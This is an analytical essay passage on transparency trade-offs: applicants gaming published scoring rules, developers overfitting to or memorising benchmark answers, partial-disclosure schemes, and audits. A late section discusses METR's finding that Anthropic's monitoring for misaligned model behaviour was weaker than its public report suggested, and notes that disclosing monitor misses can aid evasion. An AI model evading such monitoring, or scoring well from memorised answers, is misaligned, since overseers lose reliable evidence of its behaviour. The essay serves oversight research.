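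Some interviewees worried as much about their own colleagues. One tax agency did not show its auditors the risk factors behind a case because they might let those factors guide their investigation instead of the model's results. Where auditors' pay depended on the fraud they found, an auditor might also let a fraud grow before acting on it. This kind of gaming is hard to correct because auditors' findings become training data for the next model.

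Most of the interviewees' worries were hypothetical, and Veale concluded that there was no good evidence of gaming by outsiders or staff. His sample was not representative, so the interviews cannot show that gaming is rare. He also noted that the British and Dutch prison systems publish the weights of models that predict reoffending. Such models draw heavily on a prisoner's past, which the prisoner cannot change, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if a tax office published its weights.

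### Examples that do not reveal the bar

A bank could publish past cases, with the names removed and the decisions attached, to try to explain its rule without making it easy to game. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, propose leaving out the cases close to the boundary between approval and refusal. Only people near the boundary can change the bank's decision by slightly changing their features, so they are the ones who must remain unsure where the boundary is.

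Suppose the bar is 600 again. If the bank publishes a refusal at 590 and an approval at 610, an applicant at 570 knows that 40 more points will be enough, and she can buy them for €400. If the bank leaves out every case between 520 and 680, she knows only that the bar lies somewhere in that 160-point gap. If she thinks every position in the gap is equally likely, each extra point raises her chance of a loan by 1/160, which is worth about €3 to her but costs €10, so she doesn't buy any. With a gap of G points, each point is worth 500/G euros, so gaming stops paying once the gap is wider than 50 points.

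The bank therefore wants the smallest gap that still deters people, so that it can publish as many cases as possible. Yan and Zhang proved that, for simple linear models with applicants spread evenly in every direction, widening the gap never makes applicants more certain about the boundary. The result does not hold for all models, but in their experiments on real data a wider gap generally made applicants less certain.

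Applicants who know how the method works can work out the bar. If a bank removes all cases within 80 points of the bar, the published examples have a gap from 520 to 680, and the bar is at the midpoint, 600. Yan and Zhang's calculation assumes that applicants consider every rule that fits the examples equally likely, but someone who knew the method would not. The bank could make the gap uneven, for example by leaving out cases from 560 to 680, and not say how it chose the ends.

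Margin-distancing also treats every change as gaming. The applicant at 570 might have been willing to pay off a debt for good if she had known that 30 more points would be enough, but she can't learn this from the published cases, which are most useful to people far from the threshold. She could learn it from a counterfactual explanation, but that would also reveal a point on the boundary. If a bank has to give such explanations, it can hide its boundary from the public only as long as refused applicants don't share their letters.

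## How developers overfit to published test cases

Developers can change their models to suit published test cases, much as applicants can change their details to suit a published scoring rule. Suppose the bank publishes its 2,000 test loans and says who repaid. Every other lender can then try its own model on the same loans, and a customer or regulator can compare the error rates. But the comparison becomes less reliable the longer developers work with the same loans.

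Developers can overfit to a test set in two ways. The first is to score many models on it and keep whichever does best. This can inflate results even if the developers never train on the test set and its organiser keeps the answers secret, because every score reveals a little about the answers. The second is contamination, in which the test questions, usually along with the answers, get into the training data by accident or on purpose, so that the model learns the answers.

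### A thousand random guessers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much a person can learn from scores alone. It studies Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. Organisers publish the test questions but not the answers, and contestants can submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time.

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant submits 1,000 lists of coin flips. Each list gets about 50% right, give or take half a percentage point. She then reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, so a list with 49.6% becomes one with 50.4%. Every list now scores at least 50%, and the average is about 50.4%. Finally, she answers each question with the majority vote of the 1,000 lists.

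On a typical question, 504 lists are right and 496 are wrong, so the correct answer leads by 8 votes. This lead varies by chance by about 32 votes from one question to the next, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. The contestant has scored 60% without reading any of the questions. She would score 50% on new questions, because her coin flips are unrelated to them.

With k lists and n questions, and k well below n, the score is roughly

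score ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n)

Here k/n is 0.1, which gives a gain of 10 percentage points. Four times as many submissions would double the gain, and four times as many questions would halve it. Blum and Hardt's version discards the lists that score below 50% instead of reversing them. It would reach about 57% in this example, but its gain also grows with √(k/n).

Most of the gain comes from combining the lists, since the best single list out of 1,000 would score only about 51.6%. Likewise, if the bank tried twenty models that all had a true error rate of 13%, the best of them would get about 11.6% of the 2,000 test loans wrong. The gap between the measured and true error rates would be smaller if the models made many of the same mistakes, as models trained on the same data usually do.

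If the organiser publishes the answers too, nobody needs coin flips, because anyone can copy the answers and score 100%.

### Giving developers less feedback

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one point, the leaderboard would show 50% for the first list of coin flips. Only about 23 of the other 999 lists would score above 51%. Once one of them did, the next would have to score above 52% to change the displayed score, and a list has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of that. The contestant would see the same score nearly every time, so she could not tell which lists to reverse.

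When a leaderboard scores k submissions against n hidden answers, the possible error ordinarily grows with √(k/n). Blum and Hardt proved that for the Ladder it grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million would multiply the first figure by about 32 and the second by about 1.26. They also ran their attack against 4,000 hidden answers. Kaggle's usual method gave a badly inflated score, while the Ladder's score was within the range expected by chance. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking.

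Under the Ladder, an honest contestant whose model improves by half a point sees no change in score and may abandon a good idea. Contestants can also cheat by opening several accounts and getting separate feedback on each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

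Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed another method for developers who have their own training data and want to check models against a test set many times. A program holds the test set and answers each request as follows:

1. It calculates the model's accuracy on the training set and on the test set.
2. If the two figures are within a threshold of each other, say four points, it returns the training figure. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
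3. If they are further apart, it returns the test figure with some random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. The bank's model with four weights had error rates of 12% and 13%, so the program would report 12%. The model with a weight for every postcode had error rates of 4% and 18%, so the program would report a figure close to 18% and reduce the budget.

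The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which here protects test cases instead of people. Because no single test case can change the answers much, a developer cannot learn enough about any one case to fit a model to it. The program can answer a very large number of requests as long as few of them involve overfitting.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases with random features and random answers, so no model could truly do better than 50%. An analyst who picked 500 features that seemed to predict the answer in both sets would measure over 63% accuracy on the test set. With the new method, the measured accuracy stayed close to 50%. When the researchers made 20 of the features weakly informative, the method still let the analyst find a good model.

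Both methods need an organiser who keeps the answers and decides how much to reveal. Under full transparency, developers would have the whole test set on their own computers and could score as many models as they liked.

### Why the damage has been smaller than feared

The 1,000 guessers illustrate a possible effect of repeated scoring, but they don't show what developers usually do. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues examined two collections of labelled pictures, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Researchers had reused the same test pictures for almost a decade, and the answers were public. Recht and colleagues made new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could.

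Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, chance could account for only about one point. The rest of the drop might have come from developers overfitting to the old pictures or from the new ones being harder.

Later models increased their lead over older ones on the new pictures. The best ImageNet model scored 82.9% on the old pictures and 72.2% on the new ones, while AlexNet, an early model, scored 56.5% and 44.0%, so the lead grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Overfitting should have shrunk the lead, because the developers of later models had built on years of results from the same test. The order of the models also hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they could nearly reproduce the old scores by using only the easiest of the pictures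 they had collected.

This is good evidence against serious overfitting to those two test sets. It gives less reason to trust published scores, because a small change in how people chose the pictures lowered every ImageNet model's score by at least ten points. A bank whose next applicants differ a little from its past ones might have the same problem even without overfitting.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle splits the hidden answers into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the first part during the contest, and their scores on the second decide the winner. If contestants had overfitted to the first part, they would have scored worse on the second. The two scores were close in 33 of the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy. In the other contest, the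 organisers had not split the cases at random. Even among the top submissions, the gap was typically less than one percentage point.

Blum and Hardt suggest as an explanation that developers follow the rules of the Ladder without meaning to if they use the test set only to see whether their latest model is clearly better than the last. These developers ignore most of the information in the scores, whereas the contestant with the coin flips uses all of it. But this is a human habit, and software that generated and scored thousands of variants without a person choosing among them might not work the same way.

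Small test sets are also more vulnerable, as the formula suggests. Of the contests with larger gaps among the top submissions, one had a visible test set of only 90 cases, and another had a test set with recordings of only seven people. Even the bank's 2,000 loans would include only 100 defaults if 5% of the borrowers defaulted, and the bank's figure for how many defaulters it misses would come from those 100 loans alone.

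### Publishing only the best score

Developers can also mislead people by choosing which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for chatbots, has no fixed questions. A visitor types whatever they like, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The site turns the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's rating. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Among equally good versions, the one with the highest rating is the luckiest. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069,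 with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 20 points too high on average.

The paper's simulations gave larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent, at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena, as the site is now called, replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this would disappear as new votes came in. It added that the two copies' ratings were within each other's margins of error, and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, complained that the site's first replies on social media had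 not addressed the main point, that developers could pick the best score and hide the others.

Arena is right about new votes, because a version that was merely lucky will not keep winning. Its point about margins of error is weaker, because a developer that tests 27 versions benefits from luck within that margin. A rating may also attract the most attention just after a release, before many new votes have come in. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

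Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the proposal makes sense regardless of who benefits, because a reader who could see all 27 scores would know to discount the highest. Keeping scores secret can therefore make overfitting worse, even though hiding the test answers prevents it.

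Developers can also learn from the questions visitors ask, because a company usually receives the questions put to its model. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned one model with no Arena data and another with 70% Arena data. On a related test, the first won 23.5% of its comparisons and the second won 49.9%. Arena objected that the test used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result might not hold for votes by real visitors.

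### Test questions in the training data

Many test questions are on the internet, so they can easily end up in a language model's training data. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with worked answers, had been public since 2021. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty, and kept it private. Some models scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the best models of the time did about equally well on both. Models that were better at reproducing the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps between their two scores, which suggests that they had partly memorised GSM8K.

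Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, asked whether contamination changes which model ranks higher. They used the answers of 47 public models to questions from GSM8K and three other tests, in both the original wording and a paraphrase. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording, rather than about equally well on both as a model with the skill should. Paraphrasing can also make questions harder for all models, so they compared the gap between each model's two scores with the gap for Llama 2, which they treated as uncontaminated.

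Xiao and Cheng first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. This training raised accuracy on the original wording, relative to the paraphrase, by about 19 points on average. One such model fell 17 places in the GSM8K ranking when they scored it on the paraphrases. None of the 47 public models moved more than three places, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.997.

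The method cannot detect models that have trained on the paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng could identify those only by using newly written questions. All the public models are also fairly old. And if Llama 2 had itself trained on the tests, every model's score could be equally inflated without the method detecting it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that rankings were reliable than it is about whether scores were too high.

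A company choosing between two chatbots may need only the ranking to be right, but a regulator deciding whether a bank's model is accurate enough to use needs the error rate itself to be right.

### Flawed tests and leaked answers

Tests of programming ability are especially vulnerable to overfitting because their tasks often come from public projects. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, most of them reports of faults in open-source software. A model receives the report and the code from before the fault was fixed, and has to write a fix that passes the project's automated checks. The original fix is publicly available online.

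OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and for a time it was the standard measure of progress in AI programming. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop reporting scores on it. Only one of the two reasons OpenAI gave had to do with publication.

The other was that many of the checks were wrong. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks. Some checks accept only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the checks require a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentions, so a good fix with a different name fails. Other checks test for things the task did not ask for. All these flaws could also have occurred in a secret test.

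Publishing the tasks had caused contamination. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. For some tasks, each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task. Google's model did so once when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI also noticed that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required a setting that the task did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

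The flaws make leaked answers more useful. A model can't work out a name that the task doesn't mention, but it may remember the name if it has seen the original fix. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without such knowledge, a model that hadn't seen the fixes could score at most 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave room for such a model to improve on it by at most about 3 percentage points.

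OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, instead. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported on 100 of the test's public tasks. Many of the tasks had checks that barely tested the fix, and one had checks that accepted only a wrong answer.

OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks itself. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates this retraction to July. The retraction was about flawed tasks, not leaked answers, but there are also signs of leaks. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both added notes about possible memorisation to their own SWE-bench Pro scores that spring.

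The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that fails only 19.7% of all tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have lenient checks that an incomplete fix can pass, and the model may pass some of the others because it memorised the answers. Nobody can tell from the score alone how much each contributes. Ganhotra adds that OpenAI has not said which tasks it considers broken, so other developers cannot leave them out.

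Newer tests are designed to make memorised answers less useful. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, a model gets a program that it can run but not read, and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. The 200 programs are open-source, so their code may well be in the training data. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces 50 new tasks of the same kind, argues that a model that has seen the code cannot necessarily reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. That seems plausible for an obscure program, but less so for SQLite, a database whose code is widely available online.

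### Comparing public questions with hidden ones

An organiser can look for contamination by publishing half of the questions and hiding the rest. If models do better on the public half, some of them may have trained on it.

Two tests from 2026 gave different results on whether models do better on public questions than on private ones. *GIM* (2026), whose tasks each combine several kinds of thinking, compared the public and private scores of 47 models and settings. The correlation was about 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public questions. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests how well models use software tools, with 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Most models did better on the public tasks, with gaps from −0.8 to 9.6 percentage points. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models.

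*MCP-Atlas* rightly does not treat the gaps as proof of contamination. The private tasks may have been harder, which would lower every model's score on them. This cannot easily explain why the gap was larger for some companies than for others, but the paper tested only a few models from each. Models from the same company also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so several similar gaps are not independent evidence. The *GIM* result shows that a public test can remain sound at least for a while, but the test was new, and developers may have had little time to collect its public questions.

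### Trusting whoever holds the questions

Hiding all the questions would protect them better, but outsiders could not check them for mistakes. The LessWrong post could examine SWE-bench Pro only because part of it was public. If a secret test rejected correct answers in 30% of its tasks, people would see only the models' low scores and might conclude that the tasks were hard.

People also have to trust whoever keeps the questions. For example, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024 and kept nearly all of them secret. In December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about a quarter of them. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the work, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said that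 OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that some problems were being kept from OpenAI as a check. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open about the arrangement.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but its competitors did not have the same access. Even without training on the problems themselves, a company that can see them can tell what kinds of mathematics to train its models on. It can also score as many versions as it likes on problems it holds, without the Ladder's limits on feedback. Keeping the problems secret was supposed to make the test fair to every developer, but outsiders could not see that it no longer did.

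*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns about evaluators who hide some or all of how they test models, including Chatbot Arena and companies such as Scale AI that write their own private questions. The problem is greatest when developers test their own models. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. OpenAI did not say what the test contained or how it had checked the tasks, and gave no scores for other companies' models. A customer can learn little more from such scores than that OpenAI thinks its new model is better.

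Using a hidden test can expose it. To test a closed model, an organiser normally has to send the questions to the developer's computers. The developer may promise not to keep them, but the organiser cannot easily verify that. With an open-weight model, the organiser can run the test on its own machines without revealing the questions.

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard come with an account of how people reviewed the tasks, which ones they removed and how they tried to prevent leaks. Companies would have to do the same for their internal tests. An organiser could publish most of this without revealing any questions. But readers would still have to trust the account, and reviewers can miss flaws. OpenAI had three experts review each task in SWE-bench Verified before releasing it, and at least 82 flawed tasks still got through.

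### Secret tests and open training data

Contamination would be easier to find if developers published their training data, because others could search it for the test questions. Developers can do this themselves, but they have little reason to look hard for evidence that their own scores are too high. The training data summaries that California and Europe require by law are no substitute, because they may name a website without showing whether a particular question was on it.

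Without the data, outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. *CleanScore* (2026) notes that most methods for this need things ordinary users lack, such as token probabilities, access to the model's internals, or other models known to be clean. Its own method needs only right-or-wrong results on the original and a new version of each question. But if a model does worse on the new version, it may have been trained on the original or the new version may be harder, and the results alone cannot show which.

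What people can check depends on both the data and the test.

| | Public test questions | Secret test questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Public training data** | Anyone can search the data for the questions, but developers may train later models on them | The test's organiser can search the data for its questions |
| **Secret training data** | Only the developer can search; outsiders have to guess from the model's behaviour | Neither side can search without the other's help |

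Public training data and secret test questions are the best combination for measuring a model's ability. An organiser could, for example, search the published training data of the OLMo models for its secret questions before testing the models. Xiao and Cheng point out that a search for matching text misses reworded questions. It would still be far better than guessing whether the models had seen the questions, and the organiser would not have to publish them.

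Full transparency would disclose both the training data and the test cases, making it easy to check current models but harder to test future ones. An organiser could keep writing new questions, but someone would have to pay for them. The bank would also have to wait, since it cannot use a new loan as a test case until it knows whether the borrower repaid. The best combination for a language model is to publish the training data and keep the test questions secret. The bank cannot publish its training data without exposing its borrowers, but it can keep its test loans secret, which protects both the test and the borrowers.

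## Ways to disclose less than everything

The bank can let an outsider check its work without publishing its loan records or test loans. This is partial disclosure, the release of some information to some audiences. The bank could combine several forms of it.

| Form | What outsiders get | Cost it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential inspection | An oversight body reads everything and publishes a verdict | Copying, exposure, gaming and overfitting, if nothing leaks |
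| Controlled interface | Researchers send queries to a model that stays on the developer's computers | Copying |
| Secure room | Analysts work on the records and take out only results that staff have checked | Exposure of the people in the data |
| Error rates by group | Everyone can read a short table of results | All four, since the table contains neither the rule nor the records |
| Cryptographic proof | An applicant can confirm which model scored her without seeing its weights | Copying and gaming |

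### Regulators and the market

Eli Talbert, a data scientist for the US military, divides disclosure by audience in *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026). "Audit transparency" gives regulators a system's design, training data and outcomes. "Operational transparency" gives the decision criteria to the people and firms the system evaluates. A loan applicant who learns that a postcode has a weight of −60 can give a different address, but a regulator has no loan to gain from knowing it.

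Talbert considers operational transparency risky when people have strong incentives to beat the system and the skill to work out how their details affect the decision, and the system measures something other than the outcome it is meant to achieve. When all these conditions hold, he wants disclosure to regulators instead. He thinks credit scoring is such a case, because an industry now raises people's scores without making them better borrowers.

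Talbert's test seems too broad because it leaves out whether people become more deserving when they respond to the rule, which is part of Cofone and Strandburg's conditions for harmful gaming. Under his test, the rule would be kept secret even from a borrower who would respond to it by paying off a debt for good. He does accept that people should know that an algorithm was involved, what general kinds of information it used and how to contest the result.

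### Inspection in confidence

In a confidential inspection, the bank gives the inspector its 10,000 loan records, code, weights and test cases. The inspector can repeat the training, find the postcode with only one past borrower, and check the bank's claimed error rate. The public learns only the result, so rivals, neighbours and applicants get nothing they can use.

Talbert concedes that how well this works depends on how well the agency can interpret what it receives. Suppose a regulator has ten analysts to inspect 200 lenders, and each inspection takes one analyst a month. The regulator can do 120 inspections a year, so it reaches each lender about once every 20 months. If a bank retrains its model monthly, the regulator would inspect only about one in every 20 versions.

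### Queries through a controlled interface

Toby Shevlane coined the term "structured access" in 2022 for an arrangement in which developers keep a model on their own servers and let other people use it remotely. The developers restrict what people may do with the model and stop them from modifying it or taking it apart. Shevlane was mainly concerned with dangerous abilities, but the same arrangement protects against copying. A researcher could send the bank pairs of invented applicants who differ only in sex or postcode to see whether the decision changes. A less restricted interface might also return gradients, or let her fine-tune a copy of the model without downloading it.

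Limiting the number of queries protects a large model much better than a small one. Three exact probabilities are enough to copy a logistic model with two features, so any quota useful to a researcher would also let a thief copy the model, and a bank using such a model would have to rely on a contract instead. Copying a chatbot's abilities apparently takes millions of exchanges, so its developer could safely allow a researcher many thousands.

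The developer also keeps control of the research. It decides who gets an account, can read researchers' questions, and can close the account of someone whose findings embarrass it. If it changes the model, nobody can repeat the earlier tests. Researchers who have downloaded an open-weight model avoid these problems.

### Rooms that only results can leave

In a secure room, analysts can work with the actual records but cannot take them away. Talbert cites the US Census Bureau's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where researchers with approved projects work on confidential records and staff check the results before release. He suggests a similar arrangement for regulators, auditors and qualified researchers who examine algorithms.

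The checking is hard because two results that are harmless separately can reveal private information together. Suppose the bank runs such a room and releases no figure that covers fewer than ten people. An analyst asks how many of the 40 borrowers in a postcode defaulted, and the answer is three. She then asks about the 39 who were not born on a certain day, and the answer is two. Both figures pass the check, but the difference between them shows that the borrower born on that day defaulted. To prevent this, staff have to compare each request with everything the room has already released, including to other analysts. They could instead add random noise, using differential privacy to work out how much they need, but the results would be less accurate.

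A room like this does not help a borrower who thinks her own record is wrong, or a journalist who cannot wait months for approval. Whoever runs it also decides which questions justify access.

### Error rates by group

Publishing error rates is much easier. Suppose the bank's 2,000 test loans come from two groups of 1,000 borrowers, and 900 in each group repaid. Of those who repaid, the model would have refused 90 in the first group and 180 in the second. The overall rate of wrongful refusals, 15%, hides the difference between 10% for the first group and 20% for the second.

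Cofone and Strandburg argue that publishing error rates raises no concerns about gaming or trade secrets, so it is an easy way to find out where closer scrutiny is needed. Under their proposal, a large gap of this kind would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the bank could rebut by explaining the pattern. This avoids treating the gap itself as proof of illegal discrimination.

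Talbert also wants companies to report disparities, but only to regulators, and only when they are statistically significant. His worry about gaming does not justify this secrecy, because an applicant cannot raise her score by knowing that the bank wrongly refuses 20% of people like her. Requiring significance could also leave disparities that affect small minorities unreported for years. If a model wrongly refuses 90 of 900 good borrowers in one group and 180 of 900 in another, the gap is far too large to be luck. If it refuses five of 50 in one group and ten of 50 in the other, the rates are still 10% and 20%, but the difference is not significant by the usual standards.

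The test loans are all loans that the bank made, so its figures also leave out the people it turned away, who are the most important to count. To find out how many of them would have repaid, the bank would have to lend to some of them, perhaps a few chosen at random, and accept the losses.

### Proof that the stated model made the decision

An inspected model is reassuring only if the bank goes on using it. Cryptography offers a way to check this without publishing the weights. The bank first publishes a commitment to each weight, which works like a sealed envelope:

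commitment = g^weight × h^r

Here g and h are public numbers, r is a new secret random number that the bank picks for each weight, and the multiplication uses only remainders after division by a very large prime. With suitable choices, nobody can work out the weight from the commitment, and the bank cannot in practice find a different weight that matches it.

Multiplying such numbers adds their exponents, which lets an applicant check her own score. The woman with an income of €36,000, debts of €10,000 and one missed payment raises the commitment for income to the power of 36 and the commitment for debts to the power of 10. She multiplies these by the commitments for the constant and for missed payments. If the bank used the weights it committed to, the result is

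g^(40 + 36 − 20 − 8) × h^R = g^48 × h^R

where R is the same combination of the bank's random numbers. The bank tells her R and her score of 48, and she checks that they fit. If it had secretly changed the weight on missed payments from −8 to −9, her score of 47 would not have fitted. She learns nothing about the weights beyond what the score tells her. (Four applicants who pooled their exact scores could still solve for the weights, as they could without the proof. The bank can prevent this with a more elaborate proof that shows only that the score is below 50.)

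A phone could do this check in a moment. Proving a neural network's calculation takes far more computing, because the proof has to cover every step, including those that are not simple additions. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues presented zkLLM, which took up to 15 minutes on a graphics chip to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights. Without a proof, such a run takes about a second or less. If the chip costs €2 an hour, the proof costs about 50 cents. In 2025 another team proved a run of the much smaller GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. The methods have been getting faster, so the cost is probably lower by now.

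A company could prove only a random sample of its answers. Suppose it commits to all its answers and an outsider then picks 300 at random for proof. If the company had used a different model for 1% of all its answers, the chance of catching it would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. At 50 cents each, the proofs would cost €150.

A proof would confirm that the bank had applied the weight of −60 correctly, but it would not show that the model is fair or accurate, or that the details fed into it were true. It is most useful together with an inspection, in which the auditor checks that the weights she examined match the published commitments. Anyone can then tell whether a later decision came from a version of the model she had not examined.

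### How much an auditor needs to see

Auditors have often had to test AI systems through queries alone. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this "black-box" access is too weak. They want auditors to have access to the model's inner workings as well, including its weights and gradients, which would let them attack it more effectively, study how it reaches its outputs and fine-tune it to reveal hidden abilities. They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to the code, documentation, training data and results of the company's own tests.

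The bank's postcode weight shows what each kind of access adds. If there are 5,000 postcodes and the auditor tries 500 at random, she has a 10% chance of trying the one with the weight of −60. If she has the weights, she can sort them and find the −60 in seconds. She would need the training data to learn that the weight came from a single default. She could also try all 5,000 postcodes, but she could not try every input to a chatbot. If a model misbehaved only after a certain three-word phrase, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there would be a trillion phrases to try.

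*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least query access. Queries are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model and show how the system behaves, which a document about its design may not. They also carry fewer risks than stronger access. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, since both papers hold that an auditor should not rely on documents alone. The papers disagree over when queries are enough. Queries may well be enough for counting a bank's wrongful refusals, but not for finding a rare and catastrophic failure.

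### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August with some passages removed. METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, received the internal version. The report argues that Anthropic's models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what their developers intended. The argument relies partly on monitoring, in which automated systems check what the models do inside the company.

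In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

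The public could read that conclusion but not the examples behind it, and so cannot judge how serious they were. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor missed can help someone evade it. But a careful person who had read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, and a reader with more access had to point this out.

The review was only partly independent. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so they could not discover problems that the company had not written down. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact their review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after it commented.

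That month, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and no longer had a veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to Akinai (2026), in the Japanese article *Anthropic Gives Six People at METR Employee-Level Access*. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff had spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on tests, computing and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. Despite METR's greater access, the public did not see most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent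 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

One difference between the public and private versions of the August report did come out. The public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was only just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed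 the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it. Such disclosure does a company very little harm and lets readers know how far they are relying on evidence they cannot see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. That was reassuring, but the corresponding disclosure for the November assessment was not.

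### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In December 2026 the White House published a timetable it had agreed on with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

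Each company will hire its own auditor, and presumably choose and pay it. The auditor may also start a month before there are any standards to check, and the company will then have set those standards itself. A company can use such an audit to find its own mistakes, but an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

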